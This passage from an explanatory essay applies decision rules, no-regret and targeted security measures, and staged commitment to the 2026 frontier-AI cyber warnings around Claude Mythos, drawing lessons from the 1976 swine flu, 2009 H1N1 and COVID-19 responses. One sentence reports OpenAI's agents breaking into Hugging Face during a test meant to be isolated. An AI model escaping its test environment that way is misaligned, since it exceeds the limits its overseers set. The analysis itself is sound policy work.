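Druzin and colleagues also set a very low standard of evidence, since they rely on general agreement that the risk is above zero. This makes it hard to pass Steel's consistency test, because strict limits on AI might also have a nonzero chance of contributing to a catastrophe, for example by delaying a defence against a pandemic. The argument is stronger for light measures, such as requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, because it is much harder to describe how a reporting duty could lead to disaster. To justify a long halt to development, they would need to set a higher standard of evidence and argue that the danger from AI meets it while the danger from a halt does not.

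### When each rule suits an institution, and how people can abuse it

| Rule | Suits | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Range of probabilities | An institution that can defend upper and lower limits | Widen the range until it settles nothing |
| Smallest worst-case cost | An institution that could not survive the worst outcome but can reduce it | Add a more frightening scenario |
| Smallest maximum regret | A public body that must justify its choice from a fixed list of options | Add or remove an option, or make one scenario more extreme |
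| Robust decision making | A large, long-lasting investment with time for analysis | Choose the cases, or the definition of failure, to flatter a favoured plan |
| Precautionary principle | A government facing grave, irreversible harm, with moderate precautions available | Count the risks of the technology but not those of the precaution |

Public planners like minimax regret because it gives them a fixed procedure and spares them from defending probabilities. But they still have to choose the scenarios, and a few of those can determine the result. In *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, Zachary (2016) examined how National Grid, then Britain's electricity system operator, used the rule to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for the winter of 2019–20. Two of the 19 scenarios it considered, one with low demand and one with a cold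 winter, determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 could have changed considerably without affecting that figure, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

In that case the result was reasonable. Giving all 19 scenarios equal probability led to 48.0 gigawatts, almost the same figure, partly because the scenarios were fairly evenly spaced. A planner who had added one far more extreme scenario could have changed the answer a lot. Extreme AI threat scenarios are easy to imagine and hard to rule out, so whoever writes the most alarming one could have the same influence over the result.

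Companies can also exploit the rule's sensitivity to rejected options. Anderson and Zachary describe a planner who can approve any combination of three projects, X, Y and Z. When all three are available, minimax regret leads the planner to approve only Y. If Z is unavailable, the planner approves X and Y. The company behind X would therefore profit from persuading the company behind Z to withdraw, even though the planner would have rejected Z.

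An institution can guard against most of these abuses by fixing its options, scenarios and decision rule before anyone calculates the results, and asking someone with no stake in the outcome to review the most extreme scenarios. It can also apply several rules and see where they agree. For the bank's original options, the probability range, minimax cost and minimax regret all lead to buying fundamentals, and fundamentals also pay for themselves in all 24 spreadsheet cases. The choice of rule matters only for the $10 million targeted measure.

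## General security work compared with measures against one threat

The invented bank can easily justify buying fundamentals, because they cost only $1 million and help against any attack. Real institutions faced a similar choice in 2026, after Anthropic reported that an AI model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Regulators and security agencies responded with long lists of advice, most of it general security work that institutions already had good reasons to do.

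### No-regret, low-regret and targeted measures

The term "no-regret" comes from climate policy, where planners had to prepare for changes in rainfall and sea level that nobody could predict precisely. In a 2009 article on adapting to an uncertain climate, the economist Stéphane Hallegatte recommended measures that bring benefits even if the climate stays the same, such as repairing leaks in water pipes. Most of the value of a higher sea wall, by contrast, depends on how far the sea rises.

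A no-regret measure is one whose ordinary benefits cover its cost even if the threat never materializes. If they cover most of the cost, the measure is low-regret. A countermeasure against one threat usually has few ordinary benefits. The World Health Organization uses "no regrets" differently, for a policy of responding generously at the start of an emergency even if less turns out to be enough.

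Ordinary benefits are easy to exaggerate, and the decision can depend on them. Suppose the bank's fundamentals cost $5 million and save $4 million through fewer everyday break-ins and outages. The net cost is then $1 million and the threshold is 2.5%, as in the running example. Smaller savings would raise both the net cost and the threshold.

| Everyday savings | Net cost | Threshold probability |
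|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 7.5% |
| 0 | 5 | 12.5% |

Only the first row describes a no-regret measure. A security department that calls its own programme no-regret should be able to say what the programme saves in a year without an AI attack.

General security work can cost more than a measure against one threat. A hospital that replaces every outdated computer improves its security against many threats, but may not recoup the cost for years. Blocking one malicious web address takes a minute and helps against a single attacker.

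### The Mythos warning and the April briefing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. In Anthropic's tests the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), guidance from an industry body, reports that Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the Firefox browser, compared with two from an earlier Anthropic model under the same conditions. The first partners, who included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were to fix important software before attackers got similar models.

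Most of this evidence concerned capability. None of Anthropic's examples related specifically to a financial institution, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The closest was an attack on a web browser that would let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. A bank could conclude that the capability was probably real but learned little about when criminals would have it or how much damage they would do.

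On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo at the Treasury. JPMorgan's chief executive could not attend. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that the officials wanted banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. Some of these people took Powell's presence as a sign that the officials were worried about the whole financial system. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's large banks three days later.

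The Washington meeting left "no rules, no written record, and no public statement", according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article by the law student Ovais Rehman Shah on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment. Two of the country's most senior financial officials had warned the executives but given them no written guidance on what to do.

### A proposal for written records of private warnings

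Shah argues that this informality creates legal risk for the banks. If one of them later suffers a serious attack, three sets of rules could apply. Delaware courts expect company directors to maintain a system that brings major risks to their attention, and to act on red flags. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose material cyber risks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against security practices that are unreasonable given what the company knew. No court has decided whether a personal warning from the Treasury secretary counts as a red flag. Without a record, neither side in a lawsuit could easily prove what the officials said.

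He proposes that the Treasury, the banking regulators and CISA jointly issue guidance with four parts:

- It would describe the conditions that justify such a meeting, including a credible technical assessment that a model is far better than earlier tools at finding or exploiting flaws.
- It would specify who must attend, including the chief executives of systemically important banks and of major energy and healthcare organisations.
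- It would require the agencies to send a confidential written summary to those who attended, by a set deadline.
- It would require each institution to pass the summary to its board's risk committee and document its response.

Shah anticipates the objection that officials have good reasons to avoid records, because courts can demand them and they limit officials' later choices. He replies that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own accounts of what the April meeting required, and that the agencies can't correct them. This is a good answer for meetings that take place, but a weaker one for meetings that the new rules might discourage, since some officials might telephone a few executives instead, or say nothing. A short summary with a strong guarantee of confidentiality would reduce that danger.

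A summary would be most useful if it also separated what officials observed from what they inferred, and listed which of the four missing numbers they could estimate. A bank that knows only that the Treasury is alarmed can't tell whether to repair its backups or replace a particular product.

### What the authorities advised

In early May Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI exposes flaws that have accumulated over decades. In the NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026), its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, attributes the problem to technical debt, the backlog that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports that the centre advised organisations to find the systems they expose to the internet and patch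 those first, turn on automatic updates where they can, and plan to install updates faster and more often. It also advised them to replace old systems that can't be patched or bring them back into support. Beyond patching, the centre recommended steps such as getting certified under Cyber Essentials, a British standard for basic security.

On 15 May, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement to financial firms. They judged that frontier models could already do more in cyber operations than a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and lower cost. They said firms that had underinvested in fundamentals would become "progressively more exposed". According to a note at the end, the statement was not meant to introduce new expectations.

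The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned that frontier AI "may have the ability" to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, according to the FSB's summary of the letter (FSB, 2026). *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes his call for firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines. Bailey also asked firms to prepare for disruption at several of them at once, or at a shared supplier, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026).

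The table sorts these recommendations, along with the steps that Anthropic took itself.

| Recommended or adopted step | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find internet-facing systems and patch them first | Fundamentals | Most remote attackers start there |
| Install updates faster, automatically where possible | Fundamentals | Closes known flaws, whoever found them |
| Replace systems that vendors no longer support | Fundamentals, but expensive | Also reduces ordinary failures |
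| Track software from suppliers and open-source projects | Fundamentals | Needed for any supplier problem |
| Restrict access and protect networks and data | Fundamentals | Limits an intruder however they got in |
| Rebuild critical systems on empty machines | Fundamentals | Also helps after a fire or a faulty update |
| Prepare for failure at several firms or a shared supplier | Fundamentals | Also helps in an ordinary outage |
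| Consider insurance | General, but not preventive | Pays for part of the loss |
| Teach board members about frontier AI | Targeted, but cheap | Useful mainly for this kind of threat |
| Adopt AI-enabled defences | Partly targeted | Worth most against very fast attacks |
| Withhold Mythos from general release | Targeted | Delays attackers who need this model |
| Give selected companies early access to it | Targeted | Finds the flaws such models can find |

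The advice to institutions is nearly all general, partly because the authorities didn't know which flaws attackers would find, and a targeted measure requires some idea of the target. Rescorla (2026) gives another reason in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, arguing that nobody can practically stop skilled users from misusing AI models. He says developers' safeguards are only modestly effective and anyone can run an open model without them, so policymakers should concentrate on limiting the effects of misuse.

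Some institutions chose targeted measures. NHS England ordered staff to make nearly all its public source code private by 11 May because of the same AI capability, according to Steelwise's *NCSC patch wave and the NHS pulling the curtains*. Hiding the code helps only against attackers who need to read it and have not already copied it. It doesn't fix flaws, and outside programmers who might have reported them can no longer see the code.

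### What had happened by December 2026

The patch wave arrived in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, had counted 100,222 published that year by 13 November. Another tracker counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In June, researchers had expected about 66,000 for the whole year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted searches, although some of it came from organisations adding old flaws to the records.

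VulnCheck estimated that attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that had stayed steady while the total doubled. If 1.4% applied in both years, attackers exploited about 670 of the flaws published in 2025 and about 1,400 of those published in 2026. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published. More organisations can now register flaws, which increases the number published without affecting the number exploited.

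Other counts differ on whether exploitation grew. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws gained 45% more entries than in the same period of 2025, as described earlier. The Next Web reported that roughly 200 flaws had been exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Both counts could be right because the catalogue also includes old flaws and lists each one when CISA learns of the exploitation, which may have begun much earlier. Attackers may also have become faster. Carrier Management (2026) reported that, according to an adviser at the security company Recorded Future, attackers' average time to exploit a flaw had fallen from 72 hours to 24.

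In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's public record of the flaws its models had reported in open-source software and found that repairs lagged far behind discovery.

| Anthropic's public record, early November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Findings made public | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
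| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 findings had gone to the software's maintainers but were not marked as fixed. About 4% of the findings sent to maintainers were therefore marked as fixed. The record had gained almost 12,000 findings since September, but only 15 fixes.

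People could not check the findings fast enough. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by October. The company then offered maintainers a free scanning service, which passes more of the checking to them. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports they published.

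The figure of 217 understates what Glasswing achieved. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project, while companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may find and fix flaws in their own products without announcing it. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in Firefox, more than the whole public record shows. Only three of those received their own entries in the public register of flaws, so counting register entries would also miss most of Mozilla's work.

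In October, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, tested institutions' preparations. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* describes how news of the flaws leaked early and how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

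Both general security work and measures against the specific threat helped institutions in this case. Limiting access to a website was a targeted response that made sense for a few days. An organisation with a good inventory already knew which of its servers ran PHP, and one that could install updates quickly could restore access sooner.

### Whether the figures support the sceptics

A sceptic can reasonably argue that the April warning mainly created work for maintainers. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 registered flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. In June, researchers quoted by Help Net Security found that although reported flaws had surged, the small number that attackers were likely to use had not grown.

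Most of the growth in CISA's catalogue came in the second half of the year, after the June finding. The figure of two exploited flaws is also a poor measure of the danger from AI, because it covers flaws that Anthropic reported so that somebody could fix them. Attackers would not announce the flaws they found with their own models.

The absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that in April a bank saw a 50% chance that models like Mythos had greatly increased the danger. It put the chance of a major financial disaster within eight months at 20% if the models had done so and 2% if they had not. No disaster occurred. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, so the bank's probability that the danger had greatly increased falls from 50% to about 45%.

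The result depends on what those who believed the warning had predicted. If they had put the probability of a disaster within eight months at 90%, the ratio would be 0.10/0.98 and the bank's probability would fall to about 9%. The forecasts of 2026 should therefore be judged separately. The NCSC correctly predicted a flood of updates. Anyone who predicted that attackers would quickly bring down banks was wrong about the timing.

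In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Carrier Management cites a Bloomberg report that the break-in took hours and would probably have taken a human weeks. The incident is strong evidence that AI can attack real companies, but much weaker evidence that criminals are using it to do so at scale, because the attack came from OpenAI's own models with their usual safeguards removed.

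### How much fundamentals can prevent

Security fundamentals work best against flaws that already have a fix. WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and attackers still look for older ones. In the first week of September 2026, decoy computers recorded attempts to exploit flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to Zero Day Clock. These attempts don't show that any break-in succeeded, but attackers would probably stop if nobody were still vulnerable. An AI model can make these attacks easier, but it can't exploit a flaw that the institution has fixed.

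Patching protects much less against a flaw that attackers find first. Even when a fix exists, attackers can use AI to compare the old and new versions of the software and work out what the flaw was, as the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, explains in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). US federal agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, but attackers now need an average of 24 hours to exploit a flaw.

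Other basic security measures make an attack harder or limit its damage even when the flaw is unknown. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends dividing networks into separate segments so that an intruder can't move freely, blocking unexpected outgoing traffic, and requiring more than a password to log in. Working backups help an organization recover if other measures fail.

Staff time is the tightest limit. Suppose a bank's team can install 500 updates a month and usually receives 450. If the number of incoming updates doubles to 900, the backlog grows by 400 a month and reaches 2,400 after six months, which is almost five months of work. The bank can't solve this for long by asking staff to work harder. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that exhausted security staff may leave and that their expertise takes years to replace.

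Choosing which updates to rush helps more. If the bank used EPSS scores to select the 6% that fix the most dangerous flaws, it would rush 54 updates a month instead of 900. About a quarter of the updates for dangerous flaws would still wait by the EPSS developers' own figures, and more would by the outside test.

Being selective also reduces the harm that updates can do. Suppose each rushed update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious outage. Installing 54 such updates in a month instead of 900 would cut the chance of at least one outage from 59% to about 5%. Financial regulation requires banks to test changes for this reason, though ESRB acknowledges that the tests can slow urgent repairs. ESRB also lists obstacles that no bank can remove alone, including slow suppliers, open-source projects with too few maintainers, and old systems whose designers never considered security.

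These limits affect small institutions most. A regional hospital pays about as much as a large one for some security tools but has fewer specialists to run them. It may also depend on suppliers that are slow to fix their own products, and its staff cannot install an update before the supplier releases it. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports that speakers in December 2026 urged European authorities to act on poor patching by large technology companies and to find "quick and dirty" answers.

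General security work offers almost no protection against some AI threats. Faster software updates won't stop a clinical system from recommending a wrong dose, and access control won't prevent an epidemic. A bank with excellent backups may still have to close if the payment network it shares with its competitors fails. The ESRB concluded in July that there was not yet a fully effective way to reduce the systemic risk, and that any solution would require AI developers, software companies, banks and authorities to act together.

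### When "fundamentals" becomes an excuse

An institution can also use fundamentals as an excuse for doing nothing new. Managers who receive a frightening warning can reply that they are "focusing on the basics" and keep last year's budget. The British joint statement makes this easier, since it explicitly adds no expectations. Work the bank had already planned would have reduced the loss without the warning, so it is not a response to it.

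A board can test the claim by asking what has changed. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests asking for the fastest security-driven change the company made to a live system in the past year, with a real example instead of a written policy. A hospital's board might also ask when staff last rebuilt a critical system from scratch and how many days its internet-facing systems now wait for an urgent update. If the answers are the same as before the warning, the hospital has in effect decided to wait.

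Regulators could ask every institution they supervise the same questions and compare the answers. That would show them where security fundamentals are weakest and cost much less than designing a new rule for each AI model.

### When targeted measures are worth more

A targeted measure can be the better choice when it is cheap and brief. Suppose the bank already has the fundamentals in place, hears of a flaw like those in PHP, and can close its website for two days at a cost of $200,000. If this would prevent 90% of the remaining $60 million loss, or $54 million, the threshold probability is 0.2/54, or about 0.4%. Replacing the product behind the website for $10 million, as in the running example, would require a probability of 18.5% for the same protection, so the bank should be willing to close the website on much weaker evidence.

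Targeted measures are also the better choice when fundamentals barely reduce the loss. If fundamentals prevented only 5 of the bank's loss of 100 from one threat, and the targeted measure still stopped 90% of the rest, the targeted measure would prevent 85.5.

| Measure | Loss prevented | Net cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Targeted measure, added to fundamentals | 85.5 | 10 | 11.7% |
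| Targeted measure alone | 90 | 10 | 11.1% |

If the bank thought this threat had a 15% chance of occurring, and faced no others, it should buy the expensive measure and skip the cheap one. Replacing a broken encryption method may be such a case, since updating other software doesn't fix it. The bank would normally still want its backups to protect against other threats.

A third case is a fix that one organisation can make for everyone. Suppose a $10 million search of a widely used program reduces the expected loss of each of 1,000 banks by $20,000. No single bank would pay for the search, but it would reduce their combined expected losses by $20 million. This is the best argument for Project Glasswing, and it depends on maintainers being able to repair the flaws that the search finds. Anthropic or the banks could therefore do more good by paying people to check and fix flaws than by finding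 another 12,000.

Withholding Mythos was also a targeted measure, and its value depended on how soon others could match the model. In May, the Cloud Security Alliance thought other frontier models might match it within months, and open models within six months to a year. Anthropic could reverse its decision at any time, so it was giving up revenue for a limited period to allow others time to repair software.

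However, institutions could not count on sharing that advantage. According to ESRB, few EU institutions had received access to Mythos when Anthropic suspended it, citing US export controls. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic had reorganised the programme into three levels of access by October. A European bank that had made early access its main defence would have lost it for reasons unrelated to the threat, while a bank that had used those weeks to list its systems and test its backups would still have benefited from that work.

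## Committing in stages, with lessons from influenza and COVID-19

The bank in the running example can buy fundamentals now, collect more evidence, and decide on its $10 million targeted measure later. Waiting makes sense when useful information is expected, the measure is hard to reverse, and the delay does little harm.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose the bank already has fundamentals and puts the chance of the described attack at 10%. That is below the 18.5% threshold, so it declines the targeted measure for now. A perfect test would change this decision only if it showed that the attack was coming. The bank would then spend $10 million to prevent a loss of $54 million, a gain of $44 million. The chance of this is 10%, so the test is worth 0.10 × $44 million, or $4.4 million. Economists call this the value of information, and it is the most the bank should pay for any investigation.

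Information is worth most when the decision is close. A perfect test is worth only $0.4 million at a 1% chance of attack, but $8.1 million at the 18.5% threshold. At 30%, the bank would buy the measure anyway, so the test would help only by saving the measure's $10 million cost in the 70% of cases where no such attack was coming. That makes it worth $7 million.

Real tests are imperfect. If a test detects 80% of real threats and gives a false alarm in 10% of other cases, its value at a 10% chance of attack is 0.08 × 44 − 0.09 × 10, or $2.6 million. A test that gives a positive result for 50% of real threats and 30% of false ones is worth nothing here, because even a positive result would raise the bank's estimate of the chance of attack only to 15.6%, and the bank would still decline the measure.

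Lead time, the time needed to put a measure in place, reduces all these values. The table assumes a perfect test and varies the chance that, if an attack is coming, the bank receives the result and installs the measure before the attack arrives.

| Chance that the measure is ready in time | Value of a perfect test ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 |
| 75% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 25% | 0.4 |
| 18.5% or less | 0 |

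A bank can shorten its lead time without buying the measure. Suppose spending $1 million to try out the product and agree a price raises the chance of being ready in time from 25% to 75%. The value of the test then rises by $2.7 million, so the preparation is worth its cost even though the measure is not yet. The benefit of being able to act later is called option value.

Waiting is worth less if the bank can undo a purchase. If the supplier would refund $8 million after a false alarm, a mistaken purchase would cost $2 million, and the chance of attack above which buying is worthwhile would fall from 18.5% to 4.3%. At a 10% chance of attack, buying at once would then be worth $2.6 million on average, assuming it protected the bank in time. That is better than waiting for the test if the delay would leave only a 50% chance of being ready.

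### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began getting respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in four of the cases, including his. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next health secretary, reconstructs what followed.

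CDC had good reasons to worry. The virus had apparently passed from person to person, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Tests eventually confirmed 13 cases at the camp and suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. But investigators found no spread elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps or abroad.

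The CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, most members privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a figure aloud because they saw such numbers as personal judgements without scientific standing. One member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. CDC staff had discussed a stockpile the day before and rejected it, because air travellers could spread flu across the country within days, while a vaccine takes two weeks to work.

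CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo proposing a single $134 million programme to make the vaccine, plan its distribution, vaccinate the whole population and watch for the disease. He called it a "go or no go" decision, due within two weeks. The deadline came from the manufacturers, who grew vaccine in fertilised eggs. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, explain that farmers were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have halted production for several months. This was a reason to decide quickly on making the vaccine, but it did not require a decision in March on whether to vaccinate anyone.

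Officials made the threat sound more certain as they passed the warning upwards. In his memo, Sencer called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official told him it was unknown. On 15 March Mathews wrote to the president's budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976". He later explained that the probability had to be above zero, and that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to act.

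On 24 March, President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines. Ford asked for a show of hands on whether to go ahead, and every hand went up. Alexander was not there because nobody had invited him. Ford announced that day that the government would pay for enough vaccine for every American.

By July there had been no new cases for months, and most specialists thought a pandemic had become less likely. Ford asked whether anything had changed. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, so Ford continued. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that there can be "no fall-off" from an unknown probability, whereas a stated estimate could have been lowered. Suppose the experts had put the probability at 10% in March, and had thought that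 a pandemic, if one was coming, had a 60% chance of causing an outbreak somewhere by October. With no outbreak by then, their estimate would have dropped to 4.3%.

Several problems delayed the programme, including the discovery that children needed a second dose and insurers' refusal to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits. Congress passed a bill to settle the insurance problem in August, after an unexplained disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. Laboratories soon ruled out swine flu, but the scare had already increased support for the bill.

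Vaccination began on 1 October. On 11 October three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic. The county and nine states suspended vaccination. Investigators found no link between the vaccine and the deaths, and most of the programs soon resumed. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season.

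In late November, doctors in Minnesota and Alabama reported patients who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, after vaccination. CDC found that the risk appeared to be eleven times higher among vaccinated people. It was still small, at about one case per 105,000 people vaccinated and one death per 2 million. Among 40 million vaccinated people, those rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Since Fort Dix, only one more case of swine flu without a clear link to pigs had appeared, in Missouri.

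### Neustadt and Fineberg's diagnosis, and the defence

Neustadt and Fineberg did not think Ford had acted for political gain. The main faults they found in the programme included overconfidence based on little evidence, "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided", and a failure to prepare for reconsideration. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their report, they argue that officials should have separated the decision to make vaccine from the decision to give it. Vaccination could then have depended on "a trigger everyone could understand", such as a second outbreak of a given size.

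They also wanted officials to write down every assumption behind the plan, so that later reviewers could see which had failed. By autumn the list would have included the assumptions that one dose per person would be enough and that no new liability laws would be needed. They thought experts should state probabilities, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. If the experts refused, the health secretary should ask them, as Alexander had, what evidence would change the plan and what it would change to.

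Separate probability estimates for each claim would also have helped. A pandemic like that of 1918 required the virus both to spread widely and to cause very severe illness. Neustadt and Fineberg note that some committee members may have had a figure like 2% in mind for each. Multiplied together, those figures give a chance of 1 in 2,500, far below the near-certainty in Mathews's letter.

Sencer and J. Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination programme under him, defended the decision thirty years later. They argue that when people may die, it is better to err by doing too much than too little. The programme directly cost $137 million, less than $500 million in 2006 prices, while a pandemic could have cost vastly more. There was also a precedent in 1918, when an outbreak at an army camp in April preceded widespread outbreaks in late summer. If swine flu had returned, they add, protection against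 it would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis. Even so, they call the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix "worthy of serious question and debate".

Their argument justifies making the vaccine, since $137 million was cheap insurance even against a 2% chance of a pandemic. It does much less to justify deciding in March to vaccinate everyone, because no vaccine was available until the autumn. Ford could have ordered the vaccine, told the states to prepare, and waited until September to decide whether to start vaccinating. He would have had six more months of evidence, with almost no loss of protection.

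By September the choice would have been harder. Some sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. The actual programme took eleven weeks to reach about a fifth of the population, which supports the fear that stockpiled vaccine would have reached many people too late. However, people would have come forward more readily if the disease had been in the news. One compromise would have been to vaccinate the people at highest risk first and hold the rest of the vaccine in local clinics.

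### The contracts of 2009

Before the next flu pandemic, several European governments had signed contracts that reserved vaccine in advance. Many of these contracts took effect when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared phase 6, the highest level on its pandemic scale. The governments had therefore separated preparation from deployment and tied deployment to a public trigger, much as Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended.

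A new H1N1 flu virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, and WHO declared a pandemic (phase 6) on 11 June. WHO based the declaration on the virus's spread, not its severity, and described the pandemic as moderate. France ordered 94 million vaccine doses, vaccinated fewer than 6 million people and cancelled 50 million of the doses. Britain could cancel one of its two main vaccine contracts under a break clause, but had to negotiate its way out of the other.

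Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the threat, and some suspected that drug companies had influenced it. According to Inside Story, two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, instead blamed "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". They also objected that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic shortly before the outbreak, dropping the requirements that the virus be completely novel and cause widespread, severe disease. In their view, the outbreak counted as a pandemic only under the new definition.

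WHO asked an outside committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg to investigate. Fineberg had written the swine flu report with Neustadt three decades earlier. The committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. It criticised WHO for using needlessly complex phases, lacking a consistent measure of severity and keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

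The outbreak was deadlier than the first counts suggested. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated that between 151,700 and 575,400 people had died in the first year. The charge of overreaction applies most strongly to the contracts. A second trigger based on severity, or a break clause in every contract, would have let governments reduce their orders as evidence about the virus improved.

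### The lost weeks of early 2020

COVID-19 showed what happens when governments wait too long for certainty.

| Date | What people knew | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia | Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome | Laboratories began work on tests and vaccines |
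| 20 January | China confirmed spread between people | China closed off Wuhan three days later |
| 27 January | South Korea had four confirmed cases | Its officials asked companies to develop tests and approved the first on 4 February |
| 30 January | 18 countries outside China had cases | WHO declared an international emergency |
| 11 March | 114 countries had cases | WHO called the outbreak a pandemic; Italy had already locked down |
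| 23 March | Britain's hospitals faced a rapid rise in cases | Britain locked down |

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, called February 2020 a lost month. After WHO issued its highest formal alarm, most governments made few preparations until their own hospitals began to fill.

Delay was damaging because infections grew exponentially. If cases double every three days, they multiply about fivefold in a week. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry reported in 2025 that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England, or 48% of those in the first wave. That figure comes from a model, which cannot establish how people would have behaved under an earlier order. The inquiry also thought that prompt, milder measures might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

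South Korea's request to test makers on 27 January is a better model for other institutions than any lockdown. It committed the country to very little, and abandoning the tests would not have cost much if the virus had died out. From May 2020 the US government took the same approach on a much larger scale, paying companies to manufacture vaccines before trials had shown whether they worked. Nobody outside the trials received one until regulators had seen the results. In 1976 the government had not separated the decision to manufacture a vaccine from the decision to give it to the public.

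In 1976 officials could have postponed the decision to vaccinate for six months and lost almost nothing, whereas in March 2020 a week's delay mattered a great deal. An institution that receives an AI warning should therefore estimate how fast the harm would grow and how long its own measures take before deciding how much evidence to wait for.

### WHO's no-regrets policy

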